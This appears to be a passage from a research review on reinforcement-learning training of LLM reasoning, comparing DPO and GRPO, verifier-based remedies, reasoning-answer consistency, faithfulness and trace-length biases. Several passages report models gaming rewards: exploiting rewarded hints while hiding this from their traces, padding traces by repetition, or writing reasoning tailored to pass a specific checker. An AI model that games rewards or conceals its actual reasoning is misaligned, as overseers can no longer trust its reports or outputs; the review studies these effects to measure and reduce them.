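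Two gradients that are "equivalent up to positive weighting" can still point in quite different directions, because they average the same vectors with different weights. DPO gives most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly, while GRPO's weight depends on the success rate. Common implementations also divide by the length of each response, which shifts the weights again. Wu and colleagues also note that DPO in its original form learns from fixed pairs, while GRPO learns from fresh rollouts. This could matter for likelihood displacement. If probability drifts towards a response with a wrong answer, GRPO will eventually sample that response and lower its probability, whereas training on fixed pairs never samples it.

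This comparison implies that the remedy changes little merely by dropping the numerical reward. The larger change is in what counts as a good response. A developer with a process verifier could turn its verdicts into pairs for DPO or rewards for GRPO, and either way the policy would learn to distinguish traces that an answer checker scores the same.

### When checking is easier than solving

Reinforcement learning often outperforms the simpler DPO. This is surprising, because the two methods are closely related and sampling new responses adds no information about people's preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that fitting a reward model and optimising against it leads to the same policies as DPO when the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions, the optimisation is exact, and a further condition on what the policies can represent holds.

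Experimental results did not match the theorem. Models summarised posts, and GPT-4o compared each summary with one written by a person. A 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with ordinary DPO won 49.7% of comparisons, and a second pass over the data raised this to 52.2%. In *online DPO*, the model wrote 25 responses per prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. Online DPO won 56.1% when it started from the same model as ordinary DPO, and 59.3% when it started from the DPO-trained model. All the runs used the same loss and human preference data.

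*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* explains the difference with a *generation-verification gap*. For many problems, a rule that recognises good solutions is simpler than a procedure that produces them. A reward model can learn the simple rule from limited data. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for some simple rule. The paper presents this as the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, not as a proven cause.

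The argument favours fresh samples and a separate verifier over fixed pairs, but not numerical rewards over preferences, since the winning method used the DPO loss. It also suggests that a verifier helps more when checking is much easier than solving. Working out which time a trace leads to is far easier than solving the problem, so a check for contradictions should help. Confirming every step of a long proof may be nearly as hard as writing it, so the expected gain is smaller.

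A verifier's false rejections also do more harm in preference training than when it filters the output of a trained model. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes soundness errors, which accept a wrong step, from completeness errors, which reject a right one. It proves that a verifier with few soundness errors can make a weak generator's reasoning far more reliable by filtering its steps, even if the generator has only a small chance of producing a correct next step. The theorem covers models used after training, where a false rejection does little harm because the generator can try again. In preference training, a false rejection puts a sound trace on the losing side of a pair and makes it less probable, so the verifier has to keep both kinds of error low. The paper also shows that a verifier trained only on recorded examples can accept many more wrong steps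 once its verdicts change what the generator writes. This matters in preference training because every update changes what the policy writes.

### What the theorems leave to measurement

None of these theorems covers a full training run on a real model, with clipping, small groups and billions of shared parameters. Applying them to one would require quantities that have to be measured. Barzilai and colleagues leave open whether anyone can measure the task-advantage ratio in a real language model or predict it from the model's behaviour before training. Without that ratio, researchers can't use the theorem to tell whether correct steps have enough of an advantage on a given set of questions. Whether a verifier's benefits outweigh the damage from likelihood displacement is just as uncertain, because it depends on the verifier's error rates and on how similar the model's internal vectors are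 for the traces in each pair.

Mroueh's formula provides a baseline for testing. If every question had its own separate distribution, the share of contradictory traces among a question's correct responses would stay constant throughout outcome-only training. A change in that share would mean that something outside the formula, such as learning shared between questions, was making the reasoning better or worse. The overall inconsistency rate is a poorer guide because a change in accuracy alone can raise or lower it.

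## Measurements of consistency between reasoning and answer

On many of the 40 puzzle tasks that Yu and colleagues studied, outcome-only training lowered causal importance (how much the answer depends on the reasoning trace) and sufficiency (whether a second model can reach the answer from the trace without seeing the question). Neither measure counts contradictions between trace and answer. Researchers have counted those mostly in models that answer questions about images and video, and in one case in models that answer law and medical exam questions. Their results look less favorable to outcome reward than the best evidence from mathematics.

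### Answers settled before the reasoning

Let $p_k$ be the probability that the model assigns to its final answer after only the first $k$ tokens of its trace, and $p_T$ the probability after all $T$ tokens. Causal importance is then

$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence that ranges from 0 to 0.69 with natural logarithms. Suppose the model ends up 95% sure that the train arrives at 16:25. Its score is about 0.005 if it was 90% sure before the first step and stayed there until the end, and about 0.43 if it was only 10% sure until the last token.

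After training, 18 of the 40 tasks scored below 0.1, so on nearly half of them the model's answer was more or less fixed before it wrote anything. In an extreme case, a Llama model that Yu and colleagues trained in the same way wrote only "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt, as its trace for futoshiki, a number-placing puzzle.

Comparison with a control model trained to answer directly, without reasoning, shows how little such traces contribute. When both measures ended below 0.15, the control finished about 5 points ahead of the model trained to reason, but when at least one measure ended high, the reasoning model finished 18 points ahead.

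The decline is far from universal. Most tasks ended with low scores in the 1.5-billion-parameter version of the model, but sufficiency generally improved in the 7-billion version. On the hardest level of MATH, outcome-only training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Tasks with higher sufficiency before training also tended to have higher sufficiency afterwards, with a correlation of 0.62.

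### Expert traces and extra rewards

That correlation suggests giving the model better traces to start from. Yu and colleagues had a stronger model, o3-mini, write worked solutions for eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They trained the small model to imitate the reasoning but not the answers before running the usual outcome-only training. With no expert traces, sufficiency fell from about 0.2 to below 0.1. With two or eight traces it rose to around 0.45–0.5, with 64 to 0.65, and with 512 to 0.75. Causal importance reached about 0.4 with 64 traces and rose little with more. Accuracy levelled off near 30% without expert traces and finished between roughly 50% and 63% with the larger sets.

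Once the model could write these traces, outcome reward maintained and even improved their quality. Uesato and colleagues' word-problem experiment gave a similar result, with models that first imitated human solutions making few reasoning errors afterwards. Training a model to imitate traces first is a remedy that requires fewer resources than a verifier, if someone can supply the traces.

Yu and colleagues' other remedy, which needs no expert, adds either sufficiency or causal importance to the outcome reward. To save time, they computed causal importance at ten points in the trace. Rewarding either measure raised both, and accuracy stayed close to that of outcome-only training. A model could cheat on sufficiency by copying the question into the trace, but sufficiency still rose when paraphrases of the question were deleted before the second model read the trace. Three additional runs with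 the causal-importance reward gave similar accuracy, but querying GPT-4o-mini was too expensive to repeat the sufficiency runs. Neither reward reliably raised accuracy on tasks that the model could hardly solve to begin with.

Other attempts to reward faithful reasoning have gone less well. *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026) reports that a faithfulness reward and a correctness reward each rose when trained alone, but seemed to cancel out when added together, so the model learned little. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a reward for depending on the reasoning did not measurably improve on an accuracy reward, even on the quantity it targeted. The likely cause is that removing or damaging a reasoning trace changes the model's output partly because the expected text is missing, whatever it contained. A policy can then earn the reward by depending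 on the presence of a trace rather than its content.

Causal importance might have the same weakness, because truncation also disturbs the format. But sufficiency rose along with causal importance in Yu and colleagues' runs, and a second model can't recover an answer from format alone. Another result from *Why2Speak* is harder to dismiss. Three runs with the accuracy reward and different random seeds differed more from one another than runs with different rewards did. Most of the differences reported below have not been shown to exceed this variation between seeds.

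### A likelihood bonus for video questions

*GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which accepts text, images and video, on clips from head-mounted cameras. Each question states a goal and asks which of several actions should come next. The test questions have three levels: familiar kitchens, unfamiliar kitchens, and unfamiliar settings with new kinds of task. Outcome-only GRPO raised accuracy at every level, from 31.3% to 46.7% at the hardest. However, GPT-4.1 judged that the reasoning sufficiently supported the answer in only 57.9% of the trained model's responses. In one response, the reasoning recommends moving the ball to the golf tee, but the answer is "hit ball with club".

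The 57.9% consistency rate is low, but it doesn't show a decline, because the paper gives no rate for the untrained model. Chen and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to a reward that doesn't depend on the reasoning and a KL penalty that constrains a long trace more than a short answer. In their golf example, the early steps of the trained model's trace closely resemble those of the original model, but the answer has changed. If that is typical, training may have improved the model's answers without changing its reasoning much, rather than teaching it bad reasoning.

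GRPO-CARE drops the KL penalty and adds a bonus for consistency. It keeps a reference model that slowly follows the policy: every ten steps, each reference parameter moves 0.5% of the way towards the policy's current value. For a trace $\tau$ and answer $a$ to question $x$, the reference model supplies a likelihood

$$p=\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|}\pi_\phi(a_i\mid x,\tau,a_{<i})$$

where $\pi_\phi$ is the reference model and $a_i$ the $i$-th token of the answer. If the reasoning leads to the answer, $p$ should be high. Only rollouts with above-average accuracy compete for the bonus, so that a trace can't win it by leading consistently to a wrong answer. The likelihoods are capped at 0.95, and a rollout receives the bonus, typically 0.5, if its likelihood is at least the average of its competitors minus a small margin.

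In the train example, the four rollouts that answer 16:25 would compete for the bonus. The three sound ones would presumably win it, for a total reward of 1.5 each, while the contradictory one would stay at 1. The advantages would be +1.15 for the sound rollouts, +0.44 for the contradictory one and −0.98 for the wrong ones. The faulty sum would still become more probable, but less so than the sound one. The bonus has more effect on a question the model reliably answers correctly. If all eight answers were right and two of the traces contradictory, plain GRPO would give every rollout an advantage of zero, but with the bonus the contradictory rollouts would get −1.73 and the sound ones +0.58.

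However, the reference model receives the question as well as the trace. If it can predict from the question alone that the train arrives at 16:25, it may assign that answer a high likelihood after any trace, and the bonus then fails to separate good reasoning from bad. The bonus is therefore least reliable on questions that a model can answer without reasoning.

With the bonus, consistency rose to 82.4% and accuracy at the hardest level to 53.4%. Removing the KL penalty alone raised consistency to 70.0%, so about half of the improvement did not come from checking the reasoning. Chen and colleagues also tested a more direct check, in which the reference model writes its own answer from the trace and the reward depends on whether that answer is right. This gave the highest consistency, 86.4%, but accuracy at the hardest level dropped back to 49.4%, which they attribute to the randomness of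 the regenerated answers.

### Shuffling the options

*Answer-Consistent Chain-of-Thought Reinforcement Learning for Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports consistency rates before and after reinforcement learning with GRPO, starting from a model that had already had supervised training on written reasoning. GPT-4o-mini judged 85.2% of responses consistent before GRPO and 81.3% after it on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with pictures. On MMVU, which tests understanding of specialist videos, the rate fell from 82.3% to 79.7%. Human experts who checked 50 responses from each set found falls of six and four points, or three and two responses. Consistency fell in every comparison, but the changes were small.

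Their second test checks whether the model still chooses the same option when the options are shuffled and it answers again from its old trace. GRPO raised agreement on this test from 31.4% to 49.8% on MMVU and roughly doubled it on two other video benchmarks, though from a very low base. Huang and colleagues attribute the low starting scores to supervised traces, which tend to end with a phrase such as "thus the answer is (C)". After the shuffle, C is a different option, so a model that follows its trace exactly can fail. The test therefore measures whether the reasoning refers to the content of an option as well as whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

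Their remedy, ACRE, adds a reward based on the shuffle to the usual one. A rollout gets an extra 1 if both answers are right, 0.9 if exactly one is, 0.3 if the two agree on a wrong option and nothing otherwise. The second pass produces only an answer, so training took just 24% longer. Agreement after shuffling rose to 74.6% on MMVU, and judged consistency recovered to slightly above its level before GRPO.

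Huang and colleagues also sorted the mismatches of an existing model, Video-R1, on MMVU. Sound reasoning led to a wrong answer in 18.4% of samples, about seven times as often as flawed reasoning led to a right one (2.5%). The more common problem in this model was therefore sound reasoning that outcome reward marks as wrong, although discussions of outcome reward usually focus on the other kind of mismatch. When designers build preference pairs, their choice of whether to prefer sound reasoning with a wrong answer would affect most of the mismatched responses here.

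### Contradictions in law and medicine

The steepest recorded fall comes from text alone. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *CLARITY*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on multiple-choice questions from Chinese judicial exams, with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge. As accuracy doubled, inconsistent responses went from 7% to 31%. Several options can be correct at once in these questions, and the contradictions took three forms:

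- *Over-exclusion*: the reasoning rejects every option, and the answer includes one of them anyway.
- *Over-selection*: the reasoning accepts several options, and the answer includes only some of them.
- *Dissociated answer*: the reasoning settles on one option and the answer is another.

Over-selection and dissociated answers accounted for most of the increase. Lin and colleagues infer that the model had become less likely to rule options out. Contradictions appeared in 42% of responses with wrong answers and 23% of those with right answers, so part of the problem seems to be that the model has trouble settling on an answer to hard questions.

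Their accuracy figures can be used to calculate the share of correct responses with contradictory traces, which is the quantity Mroueh's formula concerns. Before training, 29.3% of answers to the legal questions were correct and 28.5% were both correct and consistent, so only about 3% of correct responses were contradictory. After training, the figures were 58.5% and 45.0%, so the share rose to 23%. On medical exam questions, the share fell from 14% to 9%, even though the overall inconsistency rate rose from 11.3% to 18.7%. The formula fixes this share only within each question, so newly solved questions could account for some of either change. Still, the share moved in opposite directions on the two exams under the same training recipe, a difference that isn't visible in the overall inconsistency rate.

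Outcome-only training produced more correct answers with matching reasoning, raising consistent accuracy from 28.5% to 45.0% in law and from 42.5% to 57.8% in medicine. But after this training, users can no longer assume, at least in law, that the reasoning matches the answer.

During training, CLARITY uses a small, general-purpose model to list the options that a response's reasoning endorses, and penalises the response if the list differs from its answer or the reasoning contains no clear verdicts. The checker needs no legal knowledge, only the ability to understand a phrase like "B is invalid because". A 7-billion-parameter checker caught 94% of the contradictions that DeepSeek-V3 found, compared with 40% for a 1.5-billion-parameter checker and 21% for one with half a billion. When Lin and colleagues had the 7-billion-parameter model look for any error in the reasoning instead, training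 on its verdicts left consistency in law at 68.2%, no better than outcome reward. That fits the earlier argument that a verifier helps most where checking is much easier than solving.

A preliminary stage on 500 questions rewards the model for discussing options one at a time, so that the checker can evaluate its reasoning. CLARITY also recombines easy questions into harder ones, which contributes to its accuracy. The table compares its results with those of the two video and image studies. All figures are percentages, and the first row gives accuracy at the hardest level.

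| Questions | Accuracy before | Accuracy, outcome-only | Accuracy with remedy | Consistency before | Consistency, outcome-only | Consistency with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person video | 31.3 | 46.7 | 53.4 | not reported | 57.9 | 82.4 |
| MathVista | 68.0 | 70.4 | 71.5 | 85.2 | 81.3 | 87.5 |
| MMVU | 61.3 | 60.8 | 65.6 | 82.3 | 79.7 | 82.8 |
| Law exams | 29.3 | 58.5 | 56.4 | 92.3 | 69.3 | 94.1 |
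| Medical exams | 49.4 | 63.6 | 66.2 | 88.7 | 81.3 | 89.5 |

Where consistency was measured before training, the remedy restores it to that level or slightly above. In law, the remedy lowers accuracy by two points. All three remedies give GRPO a numerical reward, so they provide evidence for checking the reasoning but not for using preference pairs.

Consistent accuracy can fall during outcome-only training. *Prioritizing the Best* (2026) tracks a measure that also takes the reliability of the reasoning into account, on questions that combine text and images. Plain accuracy rose from 51% to 54%, while the stricter measure peaked at about 51.2% after 20 to 30 steps and fell to 47.4% by step 140. Adding a process reward model helped little. A reward based on ranking the rollouts in a group against one another worked best. This is closer to preference training than anything in the table, though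 the reward is still a number.

### The case that outcome reward improves reasoning

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion for mathematics. They began with *Pass@K*, the chance that at least one of $K$ sampled answers is right. Outcome-only training raises Pass@K when $K$ is 1, but when $K$ is in the hundreds, the base model often catches up. Some researchers had concluded that training only helps the model find solutions more quickly that it could already produce.

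Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained model's late successes were lucky guesses. Their own measure, *CoT-Pass@K*, counts a sample as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. If $D$ of $G$ rollouts meet that condition, then

$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K=1-\binom{G-D}{K}\Big/\binom{G}{K}$$

and ordinary Pass@K has the number of correct answers in place of $D$. Of the eight train rollouts, four have the right answer and three also have the right reasoning. Pass@2 is therefore 79% and CoT-Pass@2 is 64%.

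One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, an openly published variant of GRPO, and had an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model check each trace several times. On the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, the base model caught up on Pass@K as $K$ grew, as expected, but the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every $K$ up to 1,024. The CoT-Pass@K gap was small on easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems unlike the training data.

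Their explanation rests on one assumption, which they call the *logic prior*: correct reasoning leads to a correct answer with probability $\alpha$, incorrect reasoning with probability $\beta$, and $\alpha>\beta$. They prove that, with a large enough group, the expected advantage is then positive for correct reasoning and negative for incorrect reasoning. In the train example, three of the four traces with the right sum have the right answer, as does one of the four with the wrong sum, so $\alpha$ is 0.75 and $\beta$ is 0.25. The average advantage is +0.5 for traces with the right sum and −0.5 for those with the wrong sum. The contradictory rollout still gets +1, but the other three with the same wrong sum get −1. The logic prior is close to Barzilai and colleagues' condition on the task-advantage ratio. Under either condition, training gets little signal favoring correct reasoning when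 the model can guess the answer.

In a second experiment, Wen and colleagues assessed the traces indirectly, by fine-tuning the original model on traces from different stages of DAPO training and testing it on AIME. Later traces led to higher accuracy, and fine-tuning on traces from the finished model nearly reproduced that model's single-sample accuracy. Even late traces that the checker had flagged as faulty led to better results than early traces. This would be hard to explain if training had only improved the model's guessing.

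After 400 steps of the same outcome-reward training run, the model answered most of the training questions correctly almost every time, but on the median question the checker accepted the reasoning in only about 70% of correct answers. Once every answer in a group was correct, the group gave no further training signal. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that rewarding correct answers alone may be unable to remove the remaining faults. The mathematical case for a process verifier is clearest in this situation.

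The 70% and the CoT-Pass@K results both depend on the checker. Wen and colleagues inspected some of the cases by hand and agreed with the checker's rejections, but they also note that the improvement may reflect the model learning to write reasoning in which this particular checker finds no mistake.

### Why the results differ

The effect of outcome reward on reasoning probably depends most on whether the task requires reasoning. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a faulty derivation rarely reaches the right one in a few attempts. A faulty derivation has a fair chance of reaching the right answer to a multiple-choice question, and a small model can learn to answer many of Yu and colleagues' puzzles directly. Outcome reward has improved reasoning on tasks where wrong steps usually lead to wrong answers, but has let it deteriorate on tasks where they often don't.

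Consistency is harder to measure for video and images because a model can improve its answers through better perception, using visual details that its trace never mentions. Chen and colleagues conclude from attention maps that GRPO mainly improved perception in their experiment.

Larger models may also stay more consistent, but the evidence does not separate the effect of size from other factors. Yu and colleagues saw sufficiency improve at 7 billion parameters but not at 1.5 billion, and Wen and colleagues got their favourable results at 32 billion. But Lin and colleagues recorded their fall at 7 billion. In *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs*, Zhao, Shah and colleagues (2026) found far better consistency in commercial models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro than in five open models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They take this as a sign that the problem comes from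 current open training recipes and not from the task. The commercial developers' recipes are not public, so size or data could explain the difference equally well.

Some of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. *CORA* (2026) counts a response as inconsistent if the reasoning contradicts the answer or gives no substantive evidence for it. Chen and colleagues' judge also requires sufficient support, so a vague trace fails, though it would pass if only explicit contradictions were counted. Their 57.9% and Lin and colleagues' 69.3% measure different things and shouldn't be compared directly. *Be Consistent!* (Jing, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses "consistency" to mean agreement between a model's answers to two logically equivalent questions about an image. A model that answers that the batter has hit the ball, and then that the ball is flying towards the batter, fails this test even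 if each answer matches its own trace.

### Consistent, correct and faithful

A consistent trace can be wrong from start to finish. Three of the eight train rollouts compute 16:15, which is incorrect, and give it as their answer. In CLARITY's human evaluation, experts rated 50 responses from each exam on a five-point scale. Consistency in law had risen by 25 points compared with outcome-only training, but the average correctness rating rose only from 3.0 to 3.1. In medicine, the correctness rating rose from 3.5 to 3.8.

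Consistency can conflict with correctness. Zhao and colleagues started a model's reasoning trace with a false statement, for example about which side of an object faces the camera, and let the model continue. Some models followed the false start to a wrong answer, which counts as consistent. The models that kept their accuracy best had the highest inconsistency rates, because they often gave the right answer after a trace that asserted the opposite. It's not obvious that the more consistent models are better. A model that corrected the false statement in its trace would be better than either kind, but a consistency score alone doesn't reward the correction.

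In their own GRPO runs, Zhao and colleagues found that as accuracy rose, reasoning traces became less consistent with the answers. Adding a reward for consistency restored the consistency. Training on examples that contained misleading text made the model more robust, but combining these examples with the consistency reward risked a collapse onto shortcuts.

Faithfulness is a stronger property than consistency because it requires the trace to reflect how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) expresses this as a requirement that information relevant to the answer pass from the question through the trace, not around it. Measuring causal importance tests part of this requirement, but having a judge compare the trace with the answer does not, as Zhao and colleagues say of their own measure.

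Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested faithfulness more directly in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added a hint about the answer to each question and examined cases where the hint changed the model's answer. A faithful reasoning trace should then include the hint. Traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 usually omitted it, with disclosure rates often below 20%. Outcome-only training initially improved faithfulness by a relative 63% on one set of questions and 41% on another, but faithfulness then levelled off at 28% and 20%. In another experiment, the hints pointed to wrong answers that were still rewarded. The model learned to exploit these hints on more than 99% of questions, but in five of six settings its traces disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

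Outcome reward can raise faithfulness somewhat, which is more than its critics might expect, but can still leave it well short of complete. A consistency check would miss most of the remaining unfaithfulness. Suppose the train question came with a note that the answer is 16:25, and the model copied it and then wrote out a correct sum. The trace is consistent with the answer and contains no error. A verifier that reads only the trace and the answer can't distinguish this trace from one in which the model used the sum to get the answer, so preference pairs based on its verdicts can't capture the difference.

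## Measurements of the length of reasoning traces

Length is the easiest property of a reasoning trace to measure, because counting tokens requires no judge. DeepSeek took the growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces as a sign of better reasoning, and critics of outcome-only training often point to traces that shrink. But length also depends on the loss formula, the choice of questions and the output token limit, and changing any one of these can make traces shrink during training instead of grow.

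### Growth up to the context limit

Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) used PPO, with a reward of 1 for each correct answer, to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had both already learned to imitate long traces from a larger reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, they report that both models' traces grew until they reached the 16K-token limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can handle at once. Many responses then ran out of room before reaching an answer, and accuracy fell, at some points to nearly zero.

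The share of responses that exceeded the window levelled off below 100%. An unfinished response gets no reward, so the window acts as a length penalty, but only after accuracy has dropped.

Accuracy can also rise without longer traces. When Yeo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B without the imitation stage, its score on a 500-question subset of MATH rose from 52.0% to 77.4%. Its responses became shorter, then longer again, but never longer than before training. Words such as "wait" and "recheck", which people often take as signs of self-correction, did not become much more common. The KL divergence from the original model fell as the responses lengthened again, so the KL penalty may simply have been pulling the policy back towards that model's longer responses.

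### A reward that depends on length

To control length, Yeo and colleagues replaced the fixed reward with one that varies smoothly with the number of tokens $L$, up to a maximum $L_{\max}$:

$$R(L)=b+\tfrac12\,(a-b)\Big(1+\cos\frac{\pi L}{L_{\max}}\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the reward for a response of length zero and $b$ is the reward at the limit. Correct and wrong answers have separate values of $a$ and $b$, and a response that reaches the limit gets a fixed penalty instead. The designer sets the values so that correct answers always earn more than wrong ones, short correct answers earn more than long correct ones, and short wrong answers lose more than long wrong ones.

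Suppose the limit is 16,000 tokens, the reward for a correct answer falls from 1 to 0.5 with length, and the reward for a wrong one rises from −1 to −0.5. A correct answer earns 0.93 after 4,000 tokens and 0.57 after 12,000. A wrong answer earns −0.93 and −0.57 at the same lengths. The policy therefore gets more reward if it finishes early on questions it can solve and continues on those it can't.

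This *cosine reward* stabilized both length and accuracy, and scores on other benchmarks improved. The settings mattered a great deal, and length exploded when longer correct answers earned more than shorter ones. With enough training, the policy also learned to exploit the reward by repeating itself on hard questions, which lengthened its traces. It used the word "alternatively", a rough marker of trying another approach, less often. A token count alone would not have distinguished this repetition from extra reasoning. A penalty on repeated phrases made the traces shorter and the model more accurate.

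### The length bias in GRPO

GRPO can favour long wrong answers even when its reward ignores length. The usual implementation computes the objective token by token and averages over each response. Leaving out the KL penalty, it is

$$J(\theta)=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)A_i\big)$$

where $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in rollout $i$ and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability ratio for its $t$-th token. At the start of an update every ratio is 1 and clipping has no effect, so the gradient is

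$$\nabla J=\frac1G\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{A_i}{|o_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|o_i|}\nabla\log\pi_\theta(o_{i,t}\mid q,o_{i,<t})$$

Each token therefore has a weight of $A_i/|o_i|$, apart from the common factor $1/G$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the gradient of the expected reward contains no division by $|o_i|$. The paper's corrected method, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by the same constant for every response, such as the maximum length. It also stops dividing the advantage by the group's standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to questions that the model almost always or almost never solves.

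The table compares the two methods for a group in which half the answers are right, with 1,000 as Dr. GRPO's constant.

| Response | Tokens | Weight per token, GRPO | Weight per token, Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| wrong, short | 100 | −0.01 | −0.0005 |
| wrong, long | 1,000 | −0.001 | −0.0005 |
| correct, short | 100 | +0.01 | +0.0005 |
| correct, long | 1,000 | +0.001 | +0.0005 |

Suppose a model partway through a trace is equally likely to stop, giving a wrong answer of 100 tokens, or to continue, giving a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Both answers receive zero reward, so the reward gives no reason to favour either choice. GRPO nevertheless penalises stopping ten times as heavily as continuing, which makes continuing more likely. Dr. GRPO penalises both equally, so their odds don't change. If both answers were correct, GRPO would favour stopping. The cosine reward deliberately creates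 the same two tendencies, towards longer wrong answers and shorter correct ones.

The advantages in a group always sum to zero, so the total push towards short correct answers equals the push towards long wrong ones. The bias should therefore mostly widen the gap in length between wrong and right answers.

The experiments roughly fit this. Liu, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH questions with GRPO and Dr. GRPO, and responses lengthened under both as the reward rose. Once the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO, while Dr. GRPO limited the growth. On test questions, wrong answers were much shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. The bias thus explains only part of the growth, particularly the late growth that came with little gain in reward.

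They also found that five open-source implementations of PPO divide by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't. One of the five is OpenRLHF, which Yeo and colleagues used, so the bias may have contributed to the runaway growth in their runs.

*A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that Dr. GRPO's gradients vary more from one sample to the next, which is a drawback. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends switching to Dr. GRPO when responses get longer but accuracy doesn't improve. That is a reasonable first thing to try, though the same pattern can have other causes.

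### Changing only the loss or only the questions

Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained the vision model Qwen2.5-VL-7B twice, changing only the loss function. Its responses grew longer with GRPO and steadily shorter with GSPO, a variant that computes one probability ratio for the whole response.

Like GRPO, GSPO divides by response length, which gives each token of a long response less weight. But GSPO clips whole responses at once, and with the commonly used asymmetric clip range it discards more wrong responses than correct ones. The update therefore comes mostly from correct responses, where dividing by length favours short ones. This is consistent with *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), which explains that the GRPO bias favours short responses when training only on correct samples and long responses when training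 only on wrong ones.

In another comparison, Liu, Yin and colleagues kept GSPO but changed the training questions. Responses became shorter with questions about charts, diagrams and tables, but longer after the researchers added mathematics problems. They attribute the increase to the more complex reasoning that mathematics requires. If longer traces are more often correct on a given question, an outcome reward will favour them even when the loss has no length bias.

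The LUSPO paper proposes multiplying each response's loss by its length, which cancels the division by length. Responses then grew faster, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME was higher than with GSPO, by up to 2.9 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.9 points for a 30-billion-parameter model. The results on images are less favourable to long traces. On MathVista, LUSPO beat GRPO by up to 1.6 points but GSPO by only 0.5. By those figures, GSPO did about a point better than GRPO, even though its responses were shrinking.

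### Shortening under likelihood rewards

The clearest case of shrinking traces comes from a different reward. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, rewarded a trace $z$ by the log-probability that the model then assigns to a reference answer $a^*$:

$$R(z)=\log\pi_\theta(a^*\mid x,z)$$

Like an outcome reward, this ignores what the trace contains, but it also works for tasks such as written proofs, where a program can't easily check the answer.

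The researchers trained Llama and Qwen models with 3 billion parameters. On mathematics questions with short answers, traces became shorter early in training and then recovered. This dip did not occur with a right-or-wrong reward. On proofs and general instructions, the traces collapsed and stayed short. Llama's traces for proofs fell from 474 tokens to 9, including the formatting, so the model had almost stopped reasoning. It predicted the reference proofs about as well as a model trained to write them directly.

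Kwiatkowski and colleagues tested several explanations:

- *Shorter traces earned more from the start.* They sampled 1,000 traces for each of 100 questions from the untrained model. For a given question, longer traces tended to make the reference answer less probable. On proofs this correlation vanished when they pooled all the questions, but the training algorithm compares only traces for the same question. The correlation was also absent when they used the plain probability as the reward. A rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand adds 4.6 to the log-probability and almost nothing to the probability.
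- *The model was not used to answering after a trace.* Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama to predict the answers with its own traces in place, without training the traces themselves. Traces for proofs then tended to settle at 100 to 200 tokens, but the model still did no better than direct training.
- *The traces needed protection.* They tried a stronger KL penalty, and separately a penalty for every token missing below a set length. Both kept the traces longer, and both made the predictions worse.

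The last test is unusual because it changes length directly without changing the task or the model. Longer traces did harm for these tasks and this amount of training. That may not hold with more training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues cite earlier work in which a related reward beat direct training on long answers after roughly ten times as much training. They say they have no complete explanation for the shortening.

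### Length in preference pairs

DPO does not divide by length. The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens:

$$h(y)=\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The chosen response in the earlier example has a log-ratio of 2. A 100-token response reaches this with an average log-probability increase of 0.02 per token, while a 1,000-token response needs only 0.002. Small per-token changes in a long response can therefore lower the loss as much as large ones in a short response.

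The labels determine whether training lengthens or shortens responses. At the point where the model can conclude or continue, the update makes continuing more probable if the chosen response is the longer one, and concluding more probable if it is the shorter one. The verifier may have judged only the arithmetic, but the loss uses only its choice, not the reasons for it. If chosen responses are consistently longer or shorter than rejected ones, the policy will therefore learn that difference in length too.

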